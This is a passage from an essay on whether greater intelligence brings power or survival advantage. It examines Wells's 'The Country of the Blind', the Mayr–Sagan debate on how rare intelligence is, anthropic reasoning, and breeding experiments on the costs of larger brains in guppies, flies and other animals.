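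This objection is right, and it limits what the story can show. Nuñez differs from his hosts in the information he has. For all Wells tells us, they may be about equally intelligent, so the story contains no direct contest between a more intelligent party and a less intelligent one. People who say that Wells showed a genius losing to fools have misremembered it. The story bears on intelligence only through the analogy in step 5.

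The valley's early thinkers and its doctor stand out for their intelligence and have influence, so a defender of intelligence can fairly cite them against anyone who cites Nuñez. But they are as fictional as he is, so they cannot prove that intelligence usually brings influence. Wells does not say that any of them ruled the valley. They were also all insiders, so their success fits the idea that the value of intelligence depends on conditions.

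### Changing one detail at a time

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories like this one "intuition pumps", a term he coined in criticising John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding them. In Brockman (1996), in *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"*, Dennett says that these stories are not arguments, and that they can be useful or misleading depending on how people handle them. His method for finding out which details of a story lead to its conclusion draws on advice from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted in the online essay *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, to treat the story as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs". The essay also quotes their joint warning to distrust a conclusion that depends on the story's oversimplifications.

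Dennett has applied the method to a story in which evil scientists design a man who goes on to do wrong. In remarks that Big Think published, he first replaces the scientists with an indifferent environment that produces the same man, since their wickedness is supposed to be irrelevant. If readers then judge the man differently, the scientists influenced the original judgment more than the story's inventors admitted.

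After each change to Wells's story, we should check whether Nuñez now gains power and whether a blind stranger would have gained as much from the same change. If the stranger would have, sight had little to do with Nuñez's gain.

Suppose first that Nuñez arrives with a sighted companion. Each can guard the other while he sleeps, which removes one difficulty Nuñez foresees in ruling by terror. Two men would still lose to a village in the meadow, and they would still need food. The companion helps most by giving Nuñez a way to demonstrate sight. A villager could whisper a number from one to ten to the companion at the far end of a field. The companion could hold up that many fingers, and Nuñez, standing with other villagers, could announce the number. After a dozen correct answers, the villagers would have to admit that something had passed silently between the two men. This test requires sight,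 whereas two blind strangers could guard each other just as well.

A gun would change the fight more than anything else. Nuñez could stop the advancing men from a distance at which they could hardly hurt him, and he could shoot a llama when he was hungry. Sight and the gun each make the other more useful, since a blind stranger with the same gun could fire only at sounds. But Nuñez would have to be willing to shoot, and at this point in the story he can scarcely bring himself to hit a blind man with a spade. He would also run out of cartridges and need to sleep. The gun would probably make him master of the valley for a few days, and he might stay master much longer if he had a companion to keep watch, plenty of ammunition and no qualms about shooting people.

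The effect of a year of patience is less certain, partly because Wells already gives Nuñez a good deal of time. But Nuñez rebels first, so he spends most of that time as a serf and a former madman. If he had learned the paths before making any claim, the villagers would have had no revolt to hold against him. Even then, a year might have changed him more than it changed them, since as a serf he comes close to believing in the stone roof. A blind stranger would have learned the valley's ways faster, because he would already have known how to live without sight. Patience alone would at best have made Nuñez an accepted member of the village.

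A better test would have helped Nunez convince the villagers that he could see, and the philosopher Frank Jackson described one that would suit. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagines a man called Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups. Experimenters blindfold him while they shuffle the tomatoes, and when he sorts them again he makes exactly the same groups. Jackson says that anyone who denied that Fred saw an extra colour would be repeating the mistake of Wells's villagers. Jackson used Fred to argue that physical science leaves out what experiences are like. He later rejected that argument in *Postscript on Qualia*, but the sorting test does not depend on it.

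Jackson's summary makes the villagers look more stubborn than Wells does. In the summary, Nuñez avoids ditches and wins fights, and the villagers still don't credit him with an extra sense. In Wells's story, he wins one fight, late in the story, and mostly trips before that. The villagers never see the kind of steady success that Fred's experimenters see, so it is unfair to accuse them of ignoring it.

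The valley's paths have black and white stones, so Nuñez could have copied Fred's test. He would need ten stones of each colour that felt alike, and a villager would cut a different mark on the underside of each. Standing a few paces away, Nuñez would point out the ten black ones. The villager would note their marks, mix the stones behind a wall, and lay them out again with the marks hidden for Nuñez to pick out the black ones a second time. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten stones from twenty, so a blind stranger would have less than one chance in 180,000 of picking the same ten again.

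This would prove that Nuñez could detect a difference that the villagers could not, but a sensible villager might still ask what use it was to know which stones were "black". Hanson's advice to show an advantage *within* the usual practices of the blind addresses this problem. Reporting what people are doing at the far end of a meadow would be more persuasive, because it could save someone a walk. Nuñez would not have become king this way, but he might have become a lookout or a finder of strayed llamas. He would then have kept his eyes, because nobody would have wanted to remove what made him useful.

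Changes to the valley matter as much as changes to Nuñez. If an earthquake covered the paths with rubble and broke the notched kerbs, the villagers would lose much of what lets them move confidently, and a man who could see the holes would be worth following. If there were plenty of food outside the wall, he could have stayed there and refused to recant. With a knife as well, he could have preyed on the villagers' llamas, which live on the rocks beyond the wall, and demanded terms. If the villagers heard only as well as ordinary blind people, he could have hidden more easily and perhaps slipped through the line in the meadow. He would still have been cold and hungry, so Wells's exaggeration of their hearing makes the defeat quicker and more complete but is not its only cause.

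None of the changes to Nuñez's own situation makes him king for long by itself, though a gun comes closest. A combination of them can. He can rule by force if he has weapons, an ally and his own food, or by consent if he learns the local ways, proves his sight and can offer something the villagers badly want.

### The six conditions

These changes supply the six things that Nuñez lacked. Each of these conditions must be defined more generally to apply beyond the story.

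*Numbers* are the people who will act together on each side. They include allies a newcomer wins from the other side, so one helpful villager would have given Nuñez an ally and left his opponents with one person fewer. *Equipment* covers weapons, tools, stores and anything else through which an ability takes effect. The plainest example is a gun in the hands of a man who can see.

*Independence* means being able to live without the other side's help. The party that needs the other less has the stronger position, so a party can also improve its position by becoming hard to replace. After the earthquake, Nuñez would still need the villagers' bread, but they would need his sight. *Fit with the surroundings* is how far the place and its customs present tasks that the ability helps with. A trivial ability can fit better than an excellent one, and the fit can change suddenly.

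*Time to learn* is how long a party can keep making mistakes before the mistakes kill it or ruin its reputation. For Nuñez this is shorter than his stay in the valley, because the villagers form their opinion of him on the first day. *Trust* is how willing others are to act on what someone tells them, which is different from affection. Medina-saroté loves Nuñez and thinks he is kinder than any other man, but she still asks him to have his eyes removed because she does not believe they show him anything.

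The six conditions are the main parts of *x* in *P(g, x)*, where *g* is the gap in intelligence and *x* is everything else that separates the parties. Nobody needs all six. A conqueror with enough soldiers and weapons can do without trust, at least for a while, and an adviser doesn't need weapons if everyone believes him. Meeting some conditions also helps meet others, as when Nuñez's companion provides both a guard and a way to convince the villagers.

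Intelligence can itself produce some of these conditions. An intelligent stranger can make tools, find food, recruit allies and earn trust, which Nuñez could not do by sight alone. Someone who believes intelligence is decisive therefore has to claim that a party with a large enough lead in intelligence could get whatever it lacked, from any realistic starting position, before hunger or its opponents stopped it. A critic can accept that intelligence produces allies and tools but deny that it always produces them quickly enough.

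## Why high intelligence is rare: Ernst Mayr against Carl Sagan

As far as anyone knows, natural selection has produced human-level intelligence only once. One might expect it to have done so many times if enough intelligence could get its owner allies, tools and food from almost any starting position. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr based an argument on this rarity in 1995, and Carl Sagan answered him.

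Mayr and Sagan were arguing about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers look for radio signals from other civilisations. SETI's chances of success depend partly on whether evolution tends towards intelligence, so they had to consider what intelligence is good for. Their exchange first appeared in a newsletter, Bioastronomy News, and The Planetary Report reprinted it in May/June 1996.

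### The exchange

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, Mayr begins with eight conditions for SETI to succeed and calls six of them improbable. He thinks the least likely is that life elsewhere would evolve towards high intelligence. On Earth, simple cells without nuclei were the only life for about two billion years, and none of their lineages led to intelligence in that time. Later, no fungus or plant became intelligent. Of the 60 to 80 early animal lineages Mayr counts, only one led to high intelligence, through one of about 24 orders of mammals. He guesses that as many as 50 billion species have lived, and only one of them founded a civilisation.

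Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. Mayr sees only two possible reasons why high intelligence did not. One is that natural selection does not favour it, and he notes that millions of species "get along fine" without it. The other is that it is extraordinarily hard to acquire. Brains use a lot of energy, and the human line had been separate from the chimpanzee line for nearly five million years before the big modern brain appeared. Mayr mentions a suggestion that mothers first had to stop living in trees, so that their arms were free to carry babies who stay helpless while their brains grow. He cites his own 1994 paper, "Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?", for the view that high intelligence needs a rare combination of favourable circumstances. Despite the paper's title, that conclusion concerns how hard intelligence is to acquire rather than whether it is beneficial.

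Sagan replies that SETI needs only creatures that can build and operate radio telescopes, and they need not be human. There may be many unlikely routes to such creatures that together add up to a substantial chance. He agrees that evolution does not plan ahead, but writes that "other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he sees an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record.

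Sagan also argues that intelligence can save a species. He puts the chance of a civilisation-destroying asteroid impact at about one in 2,000 per century, so any civilisation that lasts long enough must learn to find and deflect asteroids, which requires radio technology. Mayr asks how surviving one impact could select for skill in electronics. That is a good objection if Sagan means that impacts make the survivors cleverer. But impacts could also remove the civilisations that lack the technology, which is all Sagan's argument requires. NASA shifted the orbit of a small asteroid in a 2022 test, though nobody has yet had to stop one heading for Earth.

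In his second turn, Mayr says that life on Earth refutes Sagan's principle, because if being smart were better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart too. Sagan answers that some single-celled organisms did, since they are our ancestors. He adds that Mayr "cannot have it both ways". If we may generalise from Earth, we should expect other planets to have enormous numbers of species, at least one of which becomes intelligent well before its star dies. If we may not, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is worthless as well.

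Mayr replies that nobody has evidence of other planets full of species. Sagan ends by saying that he drew his tentative conclusion from Earth, as Mayr did, and that only a search can settle the matter.

### One in fifty billion

Sagan's dilemma is stronger than it may look, because Mayr's figure is a rate per species, while the prospects for SETI depend on the rate per planet. Let *p* be the chance that a given species becomes highly intelligent, and *N* the number of species a planet produces. If *p* is one in 50 billion and *N* is 50 billion, the expected number of intelligent species is *Np* = 1. If the species are independent, the chance that at least one becomes highly intelligent is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about 63 per cent. On Mayr's own numbers, then, a planet like Earth is more likely than not to produce an intelligent species.

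This result doesn't depend on the number of species. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) estimates that about one billion have ever existed, which makes *p* fifty times larger but leaves *Np* at 1. Mayr's assumptions could give a far higher total than his own estimate. If 30 million species had been alive at any one time, each lasting 100,000 years, over a trillion would have existed in 3.8 billion years. He must have assumed that far fewer were alive for most of the past.

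Species are not independent trials either. An oak and a beech inherited the same way of life from a common ancestor, so counting both as failures to evolve high intelligence counts much the same failure twice. The argument should rest on how many times high intelligence arose and how many lineages were ever in a position to evolve it.

### The observer selection effect

Sagan's optimistic calculation assumes that Earth is a typical inhabited planet. But Earth is not a random sample, because people can only debate the question on a planet with intelligent inhabitants. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2012 analysis of this problem by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Intelligence might evolve on one Earth-like planet in ten, or on one in a number with a thousand zeros. Either way, anyone who checks will find that it evolved on their own planet.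 This is an *observer selection effect*, in which the conditions needed for someone to make an observation limit what that person can observe.

The same effect weakens an argument Sagan makes about the origin of life. Life appeared soon after the early Earth became habitable, so he infers that it starts easily, although he calls this no more than a plausibility argument. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) argues that if some later step towards observers usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable, observers will appear mostly where the earlier steps happened quickly. They would then find that life started early on their own planet even if it hardly ever starts.

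Some philosophers nevertheless think that our existence is evidence that observers are common. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person should favour theories that make her own existence more likely. A theory with a hundred times as many observers as its rival then becomes a hundred times more credible relative to that rival before anyone considers the astronomical evidence, which many people find presumptuous. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, she treats herself as a random choice from the observers who exist, and the larger number of observers does not by itself make the theory more credible.

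Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, combine the probability that a particular person exists with the probability that a random draw would select her. A larger population raises the first and lowers the second in the same proportion, so her existence gives no direct evidence about the total number of observers. They also conclude that life may be rare even though it began early. If this reasoning is right, neither man can infer from humanity's existence how often intelligence arises. Sagan is then right that Mayr's figure fails, but his own optimism fails for the same reason.

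Other animals provide better evidence than humans do, because humans had to exist for anyone to hold this debate. Shulman and Bostrom treat the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants as evidence free of this bias, and conclude that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". The octopus is especially useful because its last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm, so considerable skill at solving problems has evolved more than once. But Mayr's case depends on the difference between "some intelligence" and enough to found a civilisation, and only humans are known to have reached the higher level.

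### Was the last step improbable?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life is unlikely to evolve on a planet before its star dies. He compared the age of the Earth, about five billion years, with the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. It would be a strange coincidence if it usually took about as long as a star lasts, because biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so it never evolves on most planets. On the few where it does, it often appears well into the star's life.

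Later writers developed this into the *hard-steps model*, in which evolution must pass through several very unlikely steps in a fixed order. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* grows roughly as *t*^*n*, so with several steps most successes come late. If a planet stays habitable for a time *T*, the last step, when it happens, comes on average at *nT*/(*n* + 1). That is halfway through the habitable period for one step and four-fifths of the way through for four.

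Estimates of how long Earth will remain habitable have fallen since Carter wrote. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, considers a case where humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, which fits four hard steps. He then allows for the time the planet took to change after each biological innovation. Oxygen, for example, took hundreds of millions of years to build up after bacteria began producing it. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit falls to between two and three steps. His candidates are photosynthesis that releases oxygen, perhaps the first complex cells, and the set of traits that separates humans from other animals.

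Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because the planet was unsuitable for them until recently. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and that the air reliably contained that much only from about 400 million years ago. By that estimate, much of the long wait that impresses Mayr passed before the air could have sustained humans.

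Mills and colleagues also give two reasons a trait that is not improbable might appear to have arisen only once. It may have arisen several times in lineages that died out and left no trace, or the first lineage to acquire it may have prevented others from following. Humans may have done this to the Neanderthals, though researchers still argue about why the Neanderthals died out. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

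Watson still counts human intelligence as an unlikely step, because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Even on the later date from Mills and colleagues, large animals had enough oxygen for about 400 million years before humans appeared, and none is known to have built a civilisation. Humans cannot have blocked rivals before humans existed, so blocking explains at most why we have no equals now. The later date shortens the wait for high intelligence, which weakens Mayr's case that it is hard to acquire but does not rule it out.

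Astronomers may be able to test part of the dispute. Watson predicts that they will almost certainly not find planets where life has produced an oxygen-rich atmosphere, whereas the alternative model predicts that most long-lived inhabited planets will have one. Finding oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of such life. But that discovery would mainly show that photosynthesis evolves more easily than Watson thinks, and human-level intelligence could still be extremely rare.

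### Rare does not mean useless

If Watson is right that high intelligence is very hard to acquire, that would explain why it is rare but would not show whether it helps those who have it. How often a trait arises depends on whether suitable variations occur and whether each small change along the way is beneficial, rather than on how useful the finished trait is.

Photosynthesis that releases oxygen is the best counterexample to Mayr's inference. As far as biologists know, it evolved only once, in the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria, and plants and algae acquired it by taking such bacteria into their cells. By number of origins it is as rare as high intelligence, yet it feeds most of the living world. An innovation can also evolve many times without leading to many species. Mills and colleagues report a study of innovations that evolved repeatedly, such as a tooth on the shells of some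 predatory sea snails. Of the groups that had a fossil record and had acquired such an innovation fairly recently, half to three-quarters contained five species or fewer.

Mayr's comparison with eyes has some force. A patch of skin that detects light is useful to many animals, and so is each small improvement to it. If each small increase in intelligence had been equally useful, more lineages would probably have kept adding to it. Few did, which suggests that the benefits of extra intelligence often didn't outweigh its drawbacks for an animal in its usual surroundings. This is evidence about small increases in ordinary animals, and much weaker evidence about the effects of a very large advantage.

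Sagan claimed only that intelligence helps when other things are equal, so plants and bacteria do not refute his principle either. An oak with a brain would not be otherwise equal to other oaks, because it would have to feed the brain, and it could not run from any danger the brain noticed. But every brain has to be fed, so other things are never equal, and the principle is too weak to show what Sagan wanted, that evolution will tend to produce intelligence.

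In *Evolution of Man and Its Implications for General Principles*, a chapter in a NASA volume on life in the universe, the anthropologist C. Owen Lovejoy examined whether intelligence helps a lineage by looking at what happened to animals that already had it. Elephants have large brains for their size, but only a few species survive from a much bigger group, and equally large animals with smaller brains outlasted the other species. The apes of the Miocene, more than five million years ago, were also brainy, and monkeys that bred faster largely replaced them. Lovejoy concludes that intelligence has no automatic advantage and is "a clear and unmistakable reproductive hazard", because big-brained young need long care.

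Lovejoy's cases are more relevant than a count of how many times high intelligence evolved, but two groups are too few to support such a strong conclusion. Elephants and apes differ from their competitors in diet, habitat and body size as well as brains. Lovejoy also leaves out humans, the one descendant of those apes that has spread everywhere.

### Four measures of success

Mayr treats survival as success when he remarks that other species get along fine without high intelligence. Which species come out ahead depends on how success is measured. Slijepcevic goes further than Mayr in *The Astrobiological Cat* (2019), crediting him with the argument that it is more advantageous to be stupid than smart. In the exchange, Mayr denies only that being smart is generally better.

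The table compares humans with other groups on four measures. The durations and the weight of bacteria come from Klotz (2026), *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, and the numbers of species come from Mills and colleagues. The other weights come from a 2018 census of life on Earth by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues, as reported in *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* and *The Woody Planet*.

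| Measure | Groups that do well | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Time in existence | Cyanobacteria, about 3 billion years; horseshoe crabs, over 450 million years | About 300,000 years |
| Living species | Land plants, more than 500,000 | One, among about 7,000 mammals |
| Carbon in living bodies, out of about 550 billion tonnes | Plants, about 450 billion tonnes; bacteria, about 70 billion | A small part of the 2 billion tonnes in all animals |
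| Control over other species | No other species comes close | Farming, breeding and hunting on a world scale |

Klotz prefers time in existence as a measure because it does not favour clever species, and he notes that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. But this compares a whole group of species with a single species. Mammals as a group have existed for more than 200 million years. Mayr supposed that an average species lasts 100,000 years. If so, ours has already lasted three times that long, although he added that widespread species often last for millions of years.

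Klotz also chose his examples because they survived. Over 99 per cent of all species are extinct, and nearly all of those lacked high intelligence too. A fair test would compare the share of more intelligent lineages that lasted a given time with the share of less intelligent ones that did. Klotz comes closer to such a test when he discusses mass extinctions, in which small bodies, varied diets and wide ranges helped animals survive. He points out that intelligence is not among the factors identified in these studies. This is weak evidence that intelligence did not help if the researchers did not measure it, and no species with human abilities was alive during any of the five great extinctions.

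His most serious argument is that intelligence has given humans the means to destroy themselves, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. He thinks no other way of life creates such a danger for its own species. Yet cyanobacteria, which have no intelligence, filled the air with oxygen and may have helped to freeze much of the planet. They survived, but humans might not survive a comparable disaster. Humanity's survival so far cannot settle whether intelligence is dangerous, because only a species that has not destroyed itself can ask the question.

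Organisms with no brain lead by total weight. *The sizes of life* (2023) estimates that the most living matter is found at two extremes of body size, one mainly bacteria and similar microbes and the other mainly plants. Humans do better on measures of activity. Based on the figures in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (2025), people's own travel, counted as weight multiplied by distance, comes to about 4,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, compared with well under 50 billion for all bacteria and similar microbes.

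Of the four measures, only control over other species concerns dominance, and humans lead easily on it. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that the combined weight of large land mammals, counting people and livestock, is about 4.5 times what it was before humans killed off many of the biggest wild ones. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* questions the earlier figure, so the increase may be smaller. Livestock now outweigh people, so cattle have done very well by weight and numbers, but people decide when cattle breed and die.

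## What larger brains cost and gain in animals

An animal's brain uses energy even if the animal never meets a problem that the brain can solve. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses nearly 20 per cent of the energy, according to an estimate cited in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016). If Mayr's argument from rarity is right, extra intelligence often doesn't benefit an animal enough to make up for demands like this. Biologists can test the idea more directly by breeding animals for bigger brains or faster learning, then counting how many survive and how many young they have.

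### The rule

Natural selection favours a costly ability only where its benefit in that environment exceeds its cost. To compare the two, we have to measure both in descendants. Suppose that larger-brained animals are more likely than smaller-brained ones to live long enough to breed, by a proportion *b*, but that each survivor has fewer young, by a proportion *c*. The larger-brained animals leave more descendants only if

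(1 + *b*)(1 − *c*) > 1

which is the same as *b* > *c*/(1 − *c*). If a bigger brain halves the number of young, for example, it has to more than double the chance of surviving to breed.

Whether a larger brain benefits an animal overall depends on its surroundings, and can differ from one river to the next. Skill at avoiding predators is no use on an island without any, and a brain's energy needs matter less where food is plentiful.

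### Guppies bred for larger brains

Researchers in Sweden have measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of larger brains in guppies, small fish from the rivers of Trinidad. They could weigh a guppy's brain only after killing it, so they let each pair breed at least twice first. They then bred from the young of the pairs with the largest brains for their body length and, separately, from the young of those with the smallest. Starting from three stocks of 75 pairs each, they produced three large-brained lines and three small-brained ones. After two generations, brain size differed by 9 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines, while body size was the same.

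In the group's first report, published in 2013, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at a learning task involving numbers. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, doubted that the test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Some doubt is reasonable, because the large-brained fish are also more exploratory and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, and either trait might help a fish in an unfamiliar tank.

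Judging by later tests, a larger brain seems to help guppies with some problems and not with others. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, an experiment on 96 females from the seventh generation, large- and small-brained fish did not differ in how they learned when the experimenters repeatedly switched which choice earned food.

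In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether a larger brain also helps guppies stay alive. They built six artificial streams with shallow refuges and a deep end, and put 800 marked guppies in each, divided equally between the sexes and between large and small brains. Once the fish had settled in, the researchers added to each stream one pike cichlid, a predator that ambushes and stalks small fish, and counted the surviving guppies every week for about three months. At the end, 50.2 per cent of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6 per cent of the small-brained females. Among males, 38.3 per cent of the large-brained fish and 40.0 per cent of the small-brained fish survived, a difference that could easily be chance.

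The females' advantage probably came from avoiding the predator. Large- and small-brained females had died at similar rates before the cichlids arrived, and the fish had plenty of food. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is risky. Van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator, perhaps because they needed less time to judge it (*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, 2015). Brain size made no such difference in males.

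The males' result needs another explanation, since large-brained males do learn some things faster. Males from the large-brained lines are also more colourful, which attracts females but makes the males easier for predators to see. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that this may have cancelled out any benefit of a larger brain. The experiment did not test this suggestion, although earlier work had shown that predators remove the brightest male guppies first.

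### A worked example

Kotrschal and colleagues put the loss of offspring in the large-brained lines at about 15 per cent, so *c* is 0.15. To leave more young than small-brained females, large-brained females would need a gain in survival of more than 0.15/0.85, or 17.6 per cent. Their actual gain was 50.2/43.6 − 1, or 15.1 per cent. Since 1.151 × 0.85 is about 0.98, they would leave roughly 2 per cent fewer young.

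That is so close to break-even that the method of counting matters. The calculation counts only females that survive the full thirteen weeks with the predator, but guppies breed repeatedly, so females that die earlier can leave offspring too. If females died at a steady rate throughout, the large-brained ones would live about 20 per cent longer on average and would leave 2 per cent more offspring overall (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02). Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite a 19 per cent loss of offspring from the same breeding programme, which would put the large-brained females behind by either method. Without a predator, *b* would be about zero, and they would fall behind by the full 15 or 19 per cent.

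Even this leaves out the sons, which inherit the larger brain without the gain in survival, although their colours may win them more mates. It also leaves out some of the disadvantage of having a brain that needs more energy. The researchers fed the guppies nearly as much as they would eat, but in a river a fish with such a brain might have to spend longer feeding in the open, though it might also be better at finding food. Kotrschal (2015) found a further disadvantage, which is that large-brained females grew more slowly for their first ten weeks.

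A later experiment also complicates the females' advantage. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies* reports that, compared with females kept away from predators, large survivors had larger brains for their body size, while small survivors had smaller ones. Small and large fish may escape in different ways, or predators may prefer one size, so being clever may help a guppy only once it has grown. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Leslie Aiello, an anthropologist known for the idea that large human brains evolved at the expense of the gut, was wary of extending the first results beyond guppies. She wanted to see the same work done on mammals such as mice.

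### Breeding for learning itself

Other experimenters have bred animals directly for learning ability, without measuring brains. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, did this for 51 generations. They offered flies two fruit-flavoured jellies to lay eggs on, one of which they had made bitter. Later they offered both flavours without the bitterness and bred only from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They changed the bitter flavour from one generation to the next so that an inborn preference for one fruit would not help. Over the generations, the flies became better at remembering which flavour to avoid.

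In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was short, larvae from the better-learning lines competed less well than larvae from ordinary lines. The flies had this disadvantage before they were old enough to lay eggs, so it affected them whether or not they ever used what they could learn to choose where to lay.

The trade-off also appears when researchers select for long life. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) reports that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40 per cent less well early in life, and that flies bred for better learning had shorter lives.

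The two meanings of survival advantage, staying alive and leaving descendants, can even conflict in the same animals. *The quick are the dead*, a study of pheasants that also reviews other breeding experiments, describes male worms bred to be better at learning smells. They were less active and less likely to survive, but they sired more offspring.

Competition for mates also affects how useful learning is. In The New York Times, Zimmer (2014) described an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki gave each male fly a single mate so that males no longer had to compete. After a few dozen generations, the males had become worse at learning. Males that court and fight over females evidently need some ability that monogamous males don't.

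Better learning does not always do an animal much harm. *What are the costs of learning* compared parasitic wasps bred for fast learning with ordinary ones and found no difference in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs. Learning gradually declined once the experimenters stopped selecting for it, which suggests that fast learning was a slight disadvantage. The disadvantage might have been greater outdoors, because the wasps lived in comfortable laboratory conditions and the harm to the fruit flies was clearest when food was scarce.

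Results from wild animals are harder to interpret because nobody controls what else differs between the animals. The pheasants in *The quick are the dead* learned a task before release, then had to unlearn it when the experimenters reversed the right answer. Those that were slow to adjust to the reversal lived longer in the wild. Perhaps persisting with what worked before helps where food and danger stay in the same places, and the birds that adjusted quickly might have lived longer where these kept moving.

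### Is a bigger brain a cleverer one?

Researchers who compare hundreds of species usually measure brains instead of testing learning, and they correct for body size because large animals have large brains. But the corrected figure can rise because a species has evolved a smaller body, and much of any brain is used for seeing, smelling or controlling muscles. A species may have a bigger brain because it hunts by smell, without being better at solving new problems.

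Brain size can be a misleading guide to intelligence. According to *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, 2024), several kinds of bird do about as well as great apes on a range of mental tasks, although their brains are far smaller. This is partly because birds' nerve cells are smaller and more tightly packed. *Bird brains* describes counts showing that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many nerve cells as primates with brains of similar mass, and more of them in the forebrain, which handles much of learning and planning.

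Brain size is at best a rough guide to intelligence across species, but it is less misleading within one species. In the fifth generation of the guppy experiment, for example, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and by 11.9 per cent in the number of nerve cells in the brain, with the larger brains containing more.

### Moving to new places

Large brains should be most useful where old habits no longer work, and people have unintentionally tested this by moving animals around the world. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 introductions of birds to places outside their natural range. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were more willing to try new foods and new ways of getting them. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, a later study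 of 220 bird species, found that species with relatively larger brains also had lower adult death rates under ordinary conditions.

Relative brain size also predicts success for introduced mammals, reptiles and amphibians, but not for fish. *Smart Moves*, the study of reptiles and amphibians, found the pattern in six of seven regions. In the seventh, Australasia, the smaller-brained species did better. The researchers suggest that food is scarcer there, which would make a large brain harder to feed. The inequality would predict this, but the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

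In changeable climates, too, some birds have large brains and others have small ones. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared over 1,200 species and found larger brains in places where conditions vary more. They could not tell for certain whether the larger brains evolved after the birds arrived or whether large-brained birds were the ones able to move in. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* describes grouse, which have small brains but live in some of these habitats all year. A crow can get through a northern winter by using its intelligence to find hidden or unfamiliar food, while a grouse has a digestion tough enough to live on buds and conifer needles, which are poor food but easy to find.

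### Extinction, past and present

Studies of extinction disagree about whether larger brains raise or lower the risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 living mammal species, using the ratings of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which range from "least concern" to "critically endangered". For a given body size, species with larger brains were in more danger. The researchers then used a statistical method that separates direct from indirect links. Across all the mammals, brain size had no direct effect, but it increased the danger indirectly through longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Larger brains also had a direct link with danger only among primates.

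Eric Abelson, a biologist then at Stanford, found the same overall pattern in several hundred living mammals, and small-bodied species with large brains were worst off, according to Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. But the pattern reversed when he studied fossil carnivores from the past 40 million years. For most of these species, having a brain twice as large was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time, according to UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*. Brain size made little difference for the largest tenth of species.

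Large brains also seem to have helped in the last Ice Age and the millennia after it, when many of the world's biggest animals died out. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 living ones, using the space inside the skull to estimate brain size. The survivors' brains were 83 per cent larger than those of extinct species of similar weight.

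That figure falls to 53 per cent when the comparison adjusts for the order each species belongs to, such as the primates or the carnivores, and to 14 per cent when it adjusts for the whole family tree. Much of the original difference therefore lies between whole groups. The giant sloths and armadillo-like glyptodonts of the Americas and the giant marsupials of Australia had small brains, and almost all of them died out. They also lived on continents where the animals had never met human hunters. Elephants in Africa had lived beside humans and their ancestors for a very long time, so experience as well as brains may have helped them survive.

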